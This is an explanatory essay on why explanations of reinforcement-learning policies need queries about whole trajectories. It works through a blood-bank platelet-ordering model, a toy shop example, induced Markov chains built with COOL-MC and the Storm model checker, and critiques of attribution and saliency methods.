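# Why explanations of sequential decision policies need questions about whole trajectories

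## What does a sequential decision policy do, and what is there to explain about it?

A sequential decision policy is a rule for making a long series of connected choices. It takes a description of the current situation and returns an action. That action, together with chance, leads to a new situation, and the rule is applied again. Such policies steer robots, time traffic lights, play board games and decide how much stock to order. Many recent ones are neural networks that learned by trial and error, a method called reinforcement learning. Nobody wrote down the rules these networks follow, so anyone who has to rely on one will want an explanation of what it does. Researchers have published hundreds of papers on how to explain policies. Most address either a single choice or the policy in general terms, and very few address the course of events that the choices produce together.

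### Ordering platelets

Platelets are the cell fragments that make blood clot. Hospitals give them to patients with cancer or severe bleeding, and the supply depends on voluntary donors. Platelets spoil quickly because they are stored at room temperature, where they degrade and bacteria can grow. Zhou, Fontaine and colleagues (2026), in *New frontiers in safeguarding blood component transfusions*, give the traditional shelf life as five days. Bacterial testing takes two of those days, so a blood bank has at most three days to use a unit, though a more demanding kind of culture extends the shelf life to seven days. *Therapeutic use of cold-stored platelets in humans*, a protocol for a systematic review, puts losses from expiry at up to 30% of units. Haijema, van Dijk and colleagues (2009), in *Blood platelet production with breaks*, gave 15–20% as the general figure for the United States and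 Western Europe.

Haijema and colleagues modelled the daily decisions of a regional blood bank in the Netherlands. *COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) adapts their model to test a software tool of the same name, which checks and explains neural policies. In this version, a person or a program decides each weekday how many units to order. The order arrives the next morning, too late for that day's patients, and nobody can order at weekends. Each unit keeps for five days from delivery. The bank hands out its oldest units first and throws away those that have expired. Demand is uncertain but follows a weekly pattern. The bank needs about 144 pools a week (a pool combines platelets from several donors), with an average of 32 on Wednesdays and 7 on Saturdays. The penalty for a unit short is five times the penalty for a unit wasted.

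Fridays are a good example of how these rules interact. Friday's order arrives on Saturday, and the next order, placed on Monday, arrives on Tuesday. So the stock left on Friday evening and Friday's order must together cover demand on Saturday, Sunday and Monday, which averages 7 + 13 + 26 = 46 pools, or nearly a third of the week's demand. If the order is large and weekend demand is low, units will expire on Wednesday, but if the order is small, stock may run short on Monday.

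"Shortage" here means demand that the stock on hand cannot meet. A bank that holds six units and faces a demand for eight has a shortage of two. If the demand is for six, the bank ends the day empty but has no shortage, because every patient has been served.

### States, actions and chance

The usual mathematical description of such a problem is a Markov decision process, which one can write as a tuple:

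M = (S, s₀, Act, Tr, rew)

S is the set of states, each of them a description of the situation at one moment, and s₀ is the state at the start. Act is the set of actions. Tr gives the transition probabilities: Tr(s, a, s′) is the chance that action a, taken in state s, leads to state s′. The last entry, rew, attaches a number to each state and action, high for good results and low for bad ones. (Gross's definition has two more entries, which put labels on states so that queries can refer to them.)

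In the platelet problem, a state consists of the day of the week, the number of units in stock at each remaining shelf life, and any order on its way. The actions are the possible order sizes. Demand is the only source of randomness. The rewards are penalties of five for every unit short and one for every unit that expires.

The word "Markov" refers to the assumption that the probabilities of what comes next depend only on the present state and action. The state must therefore include everything earlier that still affects those probabilities. Total stock is not enough, because ten fresh units and ten units that expire tonight give different probabilities for tomorrow's stock. Gross cites a study by Kara and Doğan (2018) in which a learning method that received the ages of perishable stock did substantially better than one that received only the quantity. The platelet model also makes the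 simplifying assumption that the policy has access to the whole state. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length overview of the field, treats this as a special case of a more general set-up in which an agent's observations may reveal only part of the state.

A policy π maps each state s to an action a, written π(s) = a. Some policies give a probability for each action instead, but the policy in the platelet study always returns the same order in the same state. It is also memoryless, meaning that its choice depends only on the present state. The past can still affect the choice through that state. If last Saturday's delivery was too large, the excess is part of Tuesday's state as old stock.

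Put a policy to work from s₀ and it produces a trajectory, one run of states and actions s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, s₂ and so on, up to an end or a time limit. With the policy fixed, only demand still varies, and the probability of a given trajectory is the product of its transition probabilities:

Tr(s₀, a₀, s₁) × Tr(s₁, a₁, s₂) × …

The same policy, starting from the same Monday, can therefore have an uneventful month or run short when demand is heavy two days in a row.

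Adding up the rewards along a trajectory gives its return. The average over all trajectories, each weighted by its probability, is the expected return, and reinforcement learning searches for a policy that makes it as large as possible:

E[ Σ γᵗ · rew(sₜ, aₜ) ]

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Gross sets it at 0.99, so a penalty a hundred steps away has about 37% of the weight of an immediate one.

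Expected return is a sensible training objective, but it reduces a policy's behavior to one number. Suppose one policy leaves one unit of demand unmet each week on average and wastes nothing, while another wastes five units a week and never runs short. If the penalty for an unmet unit is five times the penalty for a wasted one, the two policies have the same expected return, ignoring discounting. A hospital would want to know which policy it had. It might also want to know whether shortages occur on single days or several days in a row, which expected return doesn't show either.

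### Why a neural policy is hard to read

Haijema and colleagues derived order-up-to rules without a neural network. They combined simulation with stochastic dynamic programming, which finds the best action by working backwards from later states. Under an order-up-to rule, a manager sets a target level and orders enough to bring the stock up to it. In their numerical results for the Dutch bank, shortages fell from 1% to 0.1% and waste from 20% to 1%. A manager can read such a rule in a few seconds and argue about whether the target is too low.

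Gross's policy is a network with three hidden layers of 256 neurons each. With eight input numbers and 31 possible order sizes, it has roughly 140,000 adjustable weights. Anyone with the file can read these weights, or feed in a state and get the order that the policy would place. But every order depends on thousands of weights at once, and no single weight stands for "Friday" or "old stock", so reading them does not yield a rule. A list of the orders for every possible state would be exact but far too long for anyone to take in.

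Gross argues that blood bank managers will hesitate to adopt a learned policy unless they can see the reasons for the size of each day's order and tell whether the age of the stock affects it. Boute and colleagues (2022), in a research roadmap that Gross cites, name the opacity of deep reinforcement learning as a major barrier to its use in inventory control. A blood bank probably should not use a network for a problem as small as the platelet problem, since a simple rule does so well. Networks are more useful when there are too many states for dynamic programming. The platelet problem is still a good example because it is small enough for a computer to work out exactly what a network's choices lead to.

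### One choice, a whole policy, or what happens along the way

Most tools for explaining AI systems come from work on classifiers, which take one input and give one output. In *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making*, an overview presented at the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence, Baier, Keane and colleagues (2026) call this single-shot decision-making. They distinguish it from sequential decision-making, which they define as an agent making a series of related decisions over time in pursuit of a goal or reward. Earlier decisions, current observations and projected future states may all influence each decision. A single-shot decision is strictly a sequential problem of length one, but Baier and colleagues find it less interesting to explain.

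Suppose platelets kept for only one day. Each order could then be decided on its own from the cost ratio. The policy should order one more unit as long as the chance that a patient needs it is above one in six, because at exactly one in six the expected cost of running short equals the expected cost of waste. An explanation could consist of tomorrow's demand forecast and that calculation. When units keep for five days, the calculation is no longer enough, because a unit left over tomorrow may go to a patient on Thursday, make Thursday's order smaller, or expire. Its value depends on demand later in the week and on what the policy itself will order by then.

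According to Baier and colleagues, scoring how much each input feature affected a policy network's output may reveal which features influenced the choice of a specific action, but it leaves unclear how that action contributes to the long-term objective or how the agent expects to handle the possible consequences. A satisfying explanation may need concepts that don't apply to classification, such as trajectories and key events. Objectives also vary more, and can include a reward function, a goal state to reach, or a requirement on the shape of the whole trajectory. Because time passes between deciding and acting, events can occur that the agent's model did not include. The paper is a short survey that argues a position and reports no experiment of its own, but its point about consequences follows from what a policy is.

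Baier and colleagues list three things one might explain: the sequence of decisions and its influences, the algorithm that makes the decisions, and the environment. The first is too broad for the blood bank. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) offers a better fit, grouping methods by whether they explain a single action, the policy, or a sequence of interactions between agent and environment.

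An explanation of a single action answers a question such as why the policy ordered 14 units this Friday. The answer concerns one state. It might list the features that led to that choice, or describe a slightly different stock position in which the policy would have ordered less.

An explanation of the whole policy covers all states at once. It could be a decision tree that imitates the network, or a summary such as "orders rise when fresh stock is low". Either one describes a function from states to orders, without reference to time.

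What happens along a trajectory depends on demand as much as on the policy. If the same network were moved to a hospital with busier Mondays, it would place the same order in every state, but shortages would become much more frequent. Someone who knew the ordering rule completely would still have to combine it with the transition probabilities to find out how often the bank runs short and what usually happens beforehand.

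Research covers these objects very unevenly. Saulières counts 176 works that explain policies, 90 that explain actions and only 13 that explain sequences, and suspects that this reflects the influence of classifier research, where nearly every method explains either one decision or the model as a whole. The count includes papers only up to 2024, so it leaves out the most recent work, including Gross's. Even the 13 works on sequences start from a particular sequence and, for instance, pick out its most important moments or compare it with an alternative. A blood bank could use such methods to investigate one bad week, but to learn what its bad weeks have in common, it would have to ask about all the trajectories that the policy can produce, weighted by their probability.

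Baier, Keane and colleagues (2025) make a related criticism in *Explainable AI for Sequential Decision Making*, the report of the seminar that led to the AAAI overview. They write that many methods explain single actions in isolation, while summaries of entire policies are often too high-level to help. Seminar participants placed explanations on two axes, the number of states covered and the amount of time covered. An explanation of a single choice is low on both. Policy summaries cover more states, but almost no explanations extend far along the time axis.

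That second axis matters in practice to the blood bank. Gross mentions a known hazard of learned ordering policies, which is that they may systematically order too little on certain days and so cause dangerous periods of shortage. Suppose a manager suspects this of a newly trained network and wants to know whether it orders too little on the trajectories that end in shortage. The manager can't tell from single orders, since ten units can be plenty on a Tuesday with full shelves and far too few on a Friday. The overall frequency of shortages isn't enough either, because some come from unusually high demand that no reasonable order would have covered. The manager has to find the trajectories on which the bank runs short and compare the earlier orders with some standard of what would have been enough.

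## What does a state-by-state explanation fail to show?

Suppose the blood bank manager had a state-level explanation for every order in the log, each accounting for a single choice in a single state. Even if every explanation were accurate and every order looked sensible, the manager might still not find the order that caused the damage. A model with only two stock levels shows how this happens.

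### A shop with two stock levels

A shop opens with 3 units of something that does not spoil. Each day customers want either 1 unit (probability 0.7) or 3 units (probability 0.3), whatever they wanted the day before. The shop orders in the morning, before it knows the day's demand, and the units arrive the next morning. Its policy has two rules: order 1 unit when stock is 3, and order 3 units when stock is 1. Morning stock is never at any other level.

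| Morning stock | Order | Next morning if demand is 1 | Next morning if demand is 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 3, after a shortage of 2 |

The shop can run short only on a day that begins with 1 unit. On such a day the policy orders 3 units, its largest order. A state-level explanation would cite the low stock and might add that the policy would have ordered only 1 unit if there had been 3 on the shelf. The explanation is correct and the decision is good, but the 3 units arrive too late for that day's customers.

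A larger order the morning before would have helped. Stock that morning was always 3, the only level from which the shop can fall to 1, and the policy ordered 1 unit. That order also looks reasonable, because three units cover any possible daily demand and average demand is only 1.6. Someone who examined just the shortage days would find only large orders made for good reasons.

To find how often the shop runs short, let aₙ be the chance that it gets through n days without a shortage, starting from a stock of 3. With probability 0.7 the first day's demand is low, and the shop is back at 3 with n − 1 days to go. With probability 0.3 stock falls to 1. The shop then needs low demand on the second day (probability 0.7), which returns it to 3 with n − 2 days to go. So

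aₙ = 0.7 × aₙ₋₁ + 0.3 × 0.7 × aₙ₋₂, with a₀ = a₁ = 1.

The probability of having no shortage is 0.91 over two days, 0.847 over three, 0.784 over four and 0.727 over five, so the chance of at least one shortage within five days is 27.3%.

Now suppose the policy orders 3 units when stock is 3, and 1 unit when stock is 5. From either level, low demand leads to a stock of 5 the next morning and high demand leads to 3. The shop never opens with fewer than 3 units, so the chance of a shortage is zero.

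This safety requires more stock, with the morning average rising from about 2.5 units to 4.4. Whether the small order at stock 3 was a mistake depends on how the expense of holding that extra stock compares with the harm of turning customers away. Extra platelets take up shelf space and can also expire unused, but a platelet shortage is also far more serious.

### The same policy in a quieter shop

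If the original policy is used in a shop where the chance of high demand is 0.03 instead of 0.3, the same calculation gives a five-day risk of 0.35%. Attributions, usually feature importance scores, divide responsibility for an output among the inputs. Any attribution computed from the policy alone stays the same, because the policy has not changed. In both shops, raising stock from 1 to 3 lowers the order from 3 to 1, so a score for the effect of stock on the order must be the same.

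Two shops with the same score can have risks that differ by a factor of nearly eighty, so nobody can work out the risk from the score alone. Better attribution methods would not help, because the risk also depends on the transition probabilities.

Some attribution methods capture a little of the dynamics. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) scores features using Shapley values, which come from game theory. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the output when that feature becomes known, over all the orders in which the features could become known. Computing it requires a value for the policy's output when some features are unknown. Beechey and colleagues get this value by averaging over the states the policy visits, weighted by how often it visits them, so their scores can change when demand changes.

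In the shop, stock is the only feature, so its score is the order in that state minus the policy's average order. At stock 1, the score is 3 − 1.46 = 1.54 in the busy shop and 3 − 1.06 = 1.94 in the quiet one. The quiet shop has the higher score even though its risk is lower, because large orders are rarer there and the average order is smaller. The score is a sound measure of behavior, but Beechey and colleagues themselves distinguish behavior from outcomes, which are the consequences of behavior, such as expected return. They argue that earlier uses of Shapley values in reinforcement learning did not explain outcomes at all.

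Applied work shows the same division. Bezold, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control*, trained a policy to run industrial air compressors. They tested its responses to hand-built states, measured how sensitive its actions were to small changes in each input, and computed Shapley values. System pressure and forecast demand dominated its decisions, as an engineer would hope. They also report energy savings of about 4% over the installed controller. They had to run the policy over time to measure those savings, because knowing which inputs matter most doesn't reveal how much energy the policy saves.

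### What goes missing between one state and the next

The harm from the shop's small order appears a day later. With platelets the delay can be longer, since Friday's order can determine whether the bank is able to meet Monday's demand. Research on automated planning has dealt with delay for decades. Baier and colleagues point to causal links, which justify an action by its contribution to the success of the whole plan. These links can refer to the written plan that a planner produces, but a neural policy produces only the next action.

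Harm can also build up over many decisions. Suppose a policy orders 19 units every day while demand averages 20, and the bank starts with ten spare units. The repeated shortfall uses up the spare units in about ten days. But each order is only one unit below average demand, which is less than demand ordinarily varies from day to day, so a reviewer checking the orders one at a time would have little reason to object to any of them.

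Both problems also occur in a very different kind of system, agents built on language models. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026) presents a benchmark in which the task is to identify the parts of a long run that caused a given behavior. The causes often lay far from the behavior, and many unsafe behaviors had no single trigger that adequately explained them. These agents are relevant here because, like a stock policy, they act repeatedly on the results of their own actions.

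A state-level explanation also leaves out how often the policy reaches the state. In the long run, the busy shop begins 23% of its days with 1 unit in stock and the quiet shop about 3%, but the explanation of the order at stock 1 is the same for both.

The explanation also does not depend on what happens after the policy acts. In the busy shop, 30% of the days that begin with 1 unit end in a shortage, and the policy places the same order on all of these days. Its order of 1 unit at stock 3 leads to a shortage the next day only 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3). The policy chooses each order before demand is known, so an explanation of that choice cannot distinguish days that end in a shortage from days that don't.

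### Why a memoryless policy still needs a longer view

One might object that a memoryless policy chooses each action using only the current state, so an explanation of that action need not mention what happened earlier.

The low stock fully explains the shop's choice, because the shop orders 3 whenever stock is 1, however it got there. But a shortage is a consequence of more than today's stock. It also depends on yesterday's order, which adds to today's stock, and on two days of demand.

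A memoryless rule can therefore produce a pattern over time. Gross proposes looking for one such pattern, in which orders are consistently too small along paths that end in a stockout.

The objection doesn't apply to every policy. The compressor policy of Bezold and colleagues includes a recurrent component, which carries information forward from earlier inputs. The policy can therefore choose different actions for two identical readings, so an explanation based only on the current reading may be incomplete even as an account of the choice.

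### Whether value functions already contain the future

Another objection is that reinforcement learning already accounts for future outcomes. Many methods learn a value function, which estimates the expected return from each state, or a Q-function, which estimates the expected return from taking a given action in a given state and following the policy afterwards. These estimates reflect delayed and accumulated effects and how likely each future is.

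Topin and Veloso (2019), in *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, pointed out that a value function predicts total future reward, but not the outcome of an action or the sequence of actions to come. They proposed grouping states that the policy treats alike and drawing a graph of the transitions between groups, so that a person can see each decision together with what is likely to follow it.

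*What Did You Think Would Happen?* (Yau, Russell and Hadfield, 2020) argues, with a small proof, that one cannot recover expected future states from values when a problem has more than one optimal policy. In its example, the first state offers two actions, which earn nothing immediately and lead to different second states. In each second state, one action earns 2 and the other earns 1. The best value available from the start is 2 by either route, so one cannot tell from that value which route the agent will take.

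The proof covers only what one can recover from the values. Someone who also has the policy and a simulator can run the policy and watch where it goes. But Yau and colleagues wanted the future that the agent had learned to expect, which may differ from what actually happens. They therefore keep a second table during training, which stores the expected number of later visits to each state and action, discounted in the same way as the rewards. Multiplying these visits by the rewards and summing the results gives the Q-value.

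In a test on blackjack, they trained one agent on a small, fixed set of past experience. It stopped drawing cards too early, and its table showed why: it overestimated the chance of going bust. Such a table holds much more than a single value, but it still loses the order of events. An average of two shortages a month could mean two isolated bad days, or one month in five with ten shortages and none in the other four. (Splitting the value by time step restores the timing of rewards, though not the events behind them.)

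The objection is partly correct, because someone can use a value function to answer a question about trajectories if they design the reward to match the question. Suppose the reward in the shop is 1 for the first shortage and 0 for everything else, with no discounting and a limit of five days. The expected return from stock 3 then equals the probability calculated above, 0.273. But the value function learned in training matches the training reward, which in the platelet problem mixes shortages with waste and discounts both.

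### What happened to saliency maps

The best-known criticism of state-level explanations in reinforcement learning concerns saliency maps, which are heatmaps that mark the regions of an image that most affect a network's output. Researchers used them to explain how agents played video games. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, collected 46 claims from 11 papers that used saliency maps as evidence about an agent's behavior. Forty of the claims offered an explanation of what the agent had learned, but only three of those came with a further experiment to check it.

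Atrey and colleagues then ran their own checks by changing the state of the game. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. Agents tend to open a tunnel through the bricks, and the map is bright around it, which suggests the agent has learned to aim at tunnels. If so, the bright region should follow the tunnel when the researchers move it sideways. It did not reliably do so, even when they moved the ball and paddle too.

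Another experiment used Amidar, a maze game in which the displayed score was often as salient as the player's own figure. The researchers periodically reset the score to zero, replaced it with random numbers, froze it, or made it count down. The agent played worse by different amounts under these changes, mostly because it died earlier, but the saliency of the score over time stayed close to its original pattern. Changes in reward and changes in saliency were only weakly correlated, with coefficients between 0.04 and 0.27. In a third test, enemies close to the player were no more salient than distant ones, although an observer watching the game would have guessed otherwise.

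Atrey and colleagues concluded that saliency maps are useful for exploring hypotheses but cannot establish explanations by themselves. Their experiments covered two games and agents trained with one algorithm, so the exact results may not carry over. Part of the difficulty was specific to images, where it is unclear which pixels make up a "tunnel", and a stock policy whose inputs are already named quantities does not have this problem. The Amidar result matters more for inventory because it shows that behavior over a whole game can differ considerably even when saliency is very similar.

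Later work still uses saliency maps but adds tests. In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) totaled saliency by object instead of judging single images by eye, tracked the totals through training, and compared them across algorithms and reward functions. The "trajectories" in the title run through training, not through an episode of play. They found unintended strategies that the reward had encouraged and agents that relied too heavily on redundant senses, problems that performance scores alone would not have revealed. But they accept that these saliency profiles cannot show whether the policy uses a feature, so they pair them with tests of behavior. User studies are needed to test whether the maps help people understand or predict an agent.

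*IMPACT-VLA* (2026) studies robot policies that turn camera images and verbal instructions into movements. According to its review of earlier work, methods that look inside these policies' networks can link internal features to actions or to events along a trajectory, but they do not measure how an input contributes to final success through later states and actions. The paper argues that to measure this, researchers have to change the input while the robot is running and track what happens afterwards.

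### What state-level checks do find

State-level checks are still useful, as an inventory study shows. In *Structure-Informed Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inventory Management*, Maggiar, Eisenach and colleagues (2025) trained neural policies on five classic stock problems and compared them with decades of theory. Many such problems have no known formula for the best order, but mathematicians have proved some facts about how it changes with stock and earlier orders. When orders take time to arrive and unmet demand is lost, the best order never rises as stock rises, and it falls by at most one unit for each extra unit in stock or on the way. It also responds more strongly to recent orders than to older ones. Similar rules hold for perishable goods.

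The learned policies did well by the usual measure. With delivery delays of two to seven periods, they earned between 0.3% and 3.8% more than the stronger of two standard rules. With perishable goods, they came within 1% of the best order-up-to rule. But when the researchers plotted the orders for individual products across a range of stock levels, some plots showed violations of the proven rules, with the policy in places ordering more when it already had more stock.

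Average reward had not revealed these flaws. Maggiar and colleagues attribute them partly to the policy spending most of its time in one region of states. Training concentrates there, and the errors lie mostly outside it, where they barely reduce average reward. The researchers still wanted to remove the errors, because demand may drift and take the policy into unfamiliar states, and because managers are unlikely to trust a system that buys more when the shelves are fuller. For the problem with delivery delays, they added a penalty to the training objective for breaking the rules. The plots moved closer to the theory, and average reward changed by at most about a quarter of a percent.

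A question about trajectories would probably not have revealed these flaws, because a policy that almost never enters a region almost never fails there. The state-level check revealed them because theory supplied a standard for comparing orders in neighboring states, which many applications lack.

However, finding out that the flaws did little harm required a record of visited states. A policy can also pass the check and still be dangerous. The shop's original policy is an order-up-to rule with a target of 4, so it lowers its order by exactly one unit for each extra unit of stock, as the theory allows. The safe alternative is the same kind of rule with a target of 6, so both pass the check. Whether 4 is too low depends on how often two days of high demand come in a row.

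## How is a trained policy turned into a model that can be queried?

One short recursion gave the shop's five-day risk, because the shop has two stock levels and a rule that fits in a sentence. With a neural policy, a program first has to collect the rule, state by state, and combine it with the probabilities of demand. The result is an induced Markov chain, the model that remains when the policy has settled the action in every state and only chance is left:

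P(s, s′) = Tr(s, π(s), s′)

The policy's chain moves from s to s′ with the probability that the decision process gives for the policy's action in s. *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025), a paper on agents that must respect obligations, uses the same construction and calls a policy feasible if its chain meets a stated requirement from the initial state. COOL-MC builds such chains for neural network policies.

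### The platelet model

Gross writes the platelet problem in PRISM, a language for probabilistic systems. Each rule in a PRISM file specifies an action, when it is available, and the possible state changes and their probabilities. Seven state variables record the day, the stock at each shelf life and the order on its way, and an eighth records the phase of the day. Each unit in the model represents four real pools, to keep the number of states down. Stock can't exceed 30 units, or 120 pools, and Wednesday's average demand of 32 pools becomes 8 units.

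Each day has two phases. In the first, the policy chooses how many units to order, from 0 to 30. On weekdays, stock plus order cannot exceed 30 units, and at weekends the order must be zero. In the second phase, demand occurs, the remaining stock ages by a day, and the order arrives. Demand follows a Poisson distribution cut off at 20 units, with a separate mean for each day of the week. Since each phase is one step, the 200 steps in Gross's main queries cover 100 days.

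### Building the chain

The construction is a search that starts at one state and follows every path the policy leaves open:

1. Take the initial state.
2. If the state is already in the chain, or cannot affect the answer to the query, skip it.
3. Otherwise add it and attach its labels.
4. Give the state's numbers to the network and read off the action.
5. Look up in the PRISM model every state that can follow that action, and record each one with its probability.
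6. Repeat from step 2 for each of those states, until none is left.

Suppose the search has reached a Tuesday morning with two units that expire tonight and six fresh ones, and the network orders five. The next state is certain to be the same stock with five units on the way. Demand can then take 21 values, but many have the same effect. If demand is 0, 1 or 2, all six fresh units remain, because any old unit left over expires. A demand of 3 leaves five of them, a demand of 7 leaves one, and a demand of 8 or more leaves none. With the five ordered units added, there are seven possible Wednesday mornings, with stocks from 5 to 11. The search records the probability of each morning and continues from there.

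The model builder calls the network whenever it needs an action, as Gross and three co-authors describe in the 2022 paper that introduced the tool. The builder doesn't read the network's weights, so the method works for a network of any size or design. Some other verification methods translate the network into an optimization problem, which restricts the kinds of network they can handle.

COOL-MC then passes the finished chain to Storm, an open-source model checker that has been under development since 2012. For a question such as "how likely is the policy to reach a state labeled 'empty' within n steps?", the calculation is the shop's recursion on a larger scale. Let pₙ(s) be the probability from state s. It equals 1 if s has the label. Otherwise p₀(s) is 0, and

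pₙ(s) = Σ P(s, s′) · pₙ₋₁(s′)

where the sum runs over all the states that can follow s. No sampling is involved, so the answer has no statistical error.

### How much smaller the chain is

Multiplying the ranges of the eight numbers gives about 12.4 billion combinations. Most cannot occur, because total stock is limited and nobody orders at weekends. Gross reports 1,684,220 states and about 20 million transitions for the full decision process, which includes every permitted order. The chain for the trained policy has 5,209 states and 41,987 transitions. The recursion above therefore needs about 8.4 million multiplications for 200 steps, which is very little work for a computer.

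The chain's exact size depends on the query because of step 2. Once a path reaches "empty", later events can't change that, so the search can stop there. For the question whether stock ever reaches its maximum, the chain has 5,115 states. The difference between queries is much larger in Gross's study of a policy that maintains three bridges, where the chain has 27,856 states for the question whether any bridge fails and 5,174 for whether any falls into poor condition. A manager who wants to know how often shortages recur would need a chain that continues past the first shortage.

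Savings on the scale of the platelet model are not typical. In the 2022 paper, Gross and co-authors also tested an agent that dodges two moving obstacles on a ten-by-ten grid. The full model had 1,077,628 states and the chain still had a million, since obstacles that move at random can end up almost anywhere whatever the agent does. But transitions fell from 119 million to 29 million, so Storm could check the chain on a laptop, where it had run out of memory on the full model. Building the chain took 52 minutes and checking it took under four, but the check failed on a twelve-by-twelve grid.

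### Labels from the state and from the action

A query can refer only to labels, so the labels determine what anyone can ask. The simplest labels are conditions on the values in a state. In the platelet model, "full" means a total stock of 30 and "weekend" means Saturday or Sunday. Labels can also come from data. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) uses a model of intensive care in which each state represents a cluster of similar patients, described by 47 clinical measurements. The label "high_sofa" marks the states in the top quarter on a standard score of organ failure. The analyst chooses this threshold, and a different one would give different answers to the same query.

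An action label records which action the policy takes in a state. If the network orders 14 units, the state gets the label pr_14. In the sepsis study, each label names a combination of fluid and drug doses, and the most frequent one, no treatment, applied to 32.4% of the states. This percentage doesn't measure the share of patients or time without treatment, because the policy may visit some states far more often than others.

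The action in the label may not be the one the model carried out. In the bridge study, if the policy picks an action that the budget doesn't allow, the simulator substitutes the first available action in alphabetical order. The platelet model may follow the same rule, though this is an inference. If it does, and the network orders 14 units with 20 in stock, the order would exceed the limit of 30, and the simulator would substitute pr_0, the first permitted action, which orders nothing. If the label came from the network's choice, it would still show 14. The instructions that Gross and colleagues distribute with the code recommend making every action available in every state where possible to improve training, which would also keep the labels accurate.

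### What "empty" records

Gross's main safety query concerns the label "empty", which marks states with zero total stock. The paper describes reaching such a state as a complete stockout, but the printed encoding implies something narrower.

Stock changes only in the second phase, when the model subtracts demand and adds the delivery, not when the order is placed. The next morning's total is therefore the stock left at the end of the day plus the order placed that day, so it can be zero only if that order was zero.

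On the Tuesday described above, the bank has 8 units in stock and 5 on the way. Average demand on Tuesdays is 5 units, and there is a 13.3% chance that demand is 8 or more. This includes a 6.5% chance that demand is exactly 8, which the bank can meet in full, and a 6.8% chance that it is higher and some patients go without. In both cases, the bank starts Wednesday in the same state, with 5 fresh units, which is not "empty". If the network had ordered nothing, both cases would have led to "empty", even though every patient is served when demand is exactly 8.

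So "empty" misses any shortage that occurs while an order is on its way. It captures days that begin with nothing on the shelf, when any demand goes unmet. The chance of no demand on a Monday is only 0.15%, so a Monday that begins empty almost always leaves demand unmet. These shortages are severe and worth counting, but a Wednesday that begins with two units and an average demand of eight is nearly as bad and gets no label.

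The encoding also makes it useless for the manager to ask whether the policy tends to order nothing just before stock reaches "empty". Unless the run began with no stock, the previous day's order was always zero, because the state cannot arise in any other way. If stock reaches "empty" on a Sunday or Monday morning, the policy didn't choose that zero order, since the model forbids orders on Saturday and Sunday.

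The published results fit this reading. In the printed model, Friday's stock and Friday's order together cannot exceed 30 units, and nothing else arrives in time to meet demand from Friday to Monday, which averages 18 units. If demand over those four days exceeds 30, which has a probability of about 0.33%, the bank runs short under any policy. Over 100 days, every policy therefore has a more than 4% chance of at least one shortage. Yet Gross reports a probability of 2.9% that the trained policy reaches "empty" in that time, and about 3 in 10 billion for the best possible policy. Both figures are too low for "empty" to mean unmet demand.

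All of this is an inference from the paper's encoding and figures. The PRISM file in the tool's public repository would show whether it is correct, and may differ from the printed description.

### Labels that carry memory

The chain has the same Wednesday state for demands of 8 and 12, so no condition on that state's numbers can separate the day without a shortage from the day with a shortage of four. A better threshold therefore would not make "empty" a label for shortage. The shop has the same problem, because a morning stock of 3 can follow either a quiet day or a shortage.

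Adding a variable to the state fixes this. In the platelet model, it could be a flag that the demand phase sets to 1 when demand exceeds stock and to 0 otherwise. The five-unit Wednesday then splits into two states, and "shortage" can label the one where the flag is 1. The flag at most doubles the number of states. The network learned from shortages through the training penalty, even though the "empty" label doesn't record them.

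Questions about patterns over several days need the same treatment. Suppose the manager wants a label for "has ordered little three days running". Stock by age is an unreliable record of earlier orders, because two units that arrived on Monday may be all that is left of a large delivery. The analyst can instead add a counter that goes up by one after each small order, to a maximum of three, and returns to zero after any other order. It is better to leave the counter unchanged at weekends, because if the compulsory zero orders counted as small, every Monday would begin with the counter at two or more.

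More complicated patterns, such as a small order followed by a large one within the same week, need a small automaton, which is a set of memory states with a rule for moving between them as labels occur. The analyst runs the automaton alongside the model, and each state of the combined chain pairs a model state with an automaton state. With the four-valued counter, a chain of 5,209 states would grow to at most 20,836.

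A counter added to the state only for a query should not change what the policy does, so it has to stay hidden from the network, which was trained without it. COOL-MC has a setting that withholds chosen variables from the policy. The bridge model also has counters in its state, for the year within a four-year budget cycle and the money left, but the network receives these as inputs and can act on them.

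### When is an order too small?

An action label gives only a quantity, so a label for under-orders needs a reference order to compare with.

One reference order can be calculated from just the demand figures and the cost ratio. For platelets that keep for a single day, the one-in-six rule means holding enough stock to cover demand with a probability of five in six. Tuesday's order arrives on Wednesday and the next order arrives on Thursday, so Tuesday's stock and order together have to cover two days, with an average demand of 13 units. Covering that demand with a probability of at least five in six takes 16 units. On Friday, the stock and order have to cover four days, with an average demand of 18 units, which takes 22. With 12 units on the shelf, the reference order is therefore 4 on Tuesday and 10 on Friday. An order of 6 is two more than the reference on Tuesday and four less on Friday.

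This demand quantile is easy to compute and explain, but it is rough. It treats every leftover unit as waste, although most leftovers go to a patient the next day, so the true target is probably somewhat higher. It also ignores when units expire. If ten of Friday's 12 units expire that night, they can't be used on Monday, so an order that reaches the target may still be far too small.

Managers could instead use the order-up-to levels of an established rule. *Blood platelet production with breaks* found such rules to be nearly optimal, so an order well below the level departs from a rule known to work. The quantile is also an order-up-to level, but it comes from a formula rather than from optimization and simulation of the whole week. Both ignore the age of the stock, which can matter more in practice than in Gross's model. Haijema, van der Wal and van Dijk, in *Blood Platelet Production*,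 distinguish demand for young platelets, mainly from cancer and blood-disease wards, from demand that platelets of any age can meet, so a bank could be at its target level and still have nothing suitable for some patients.

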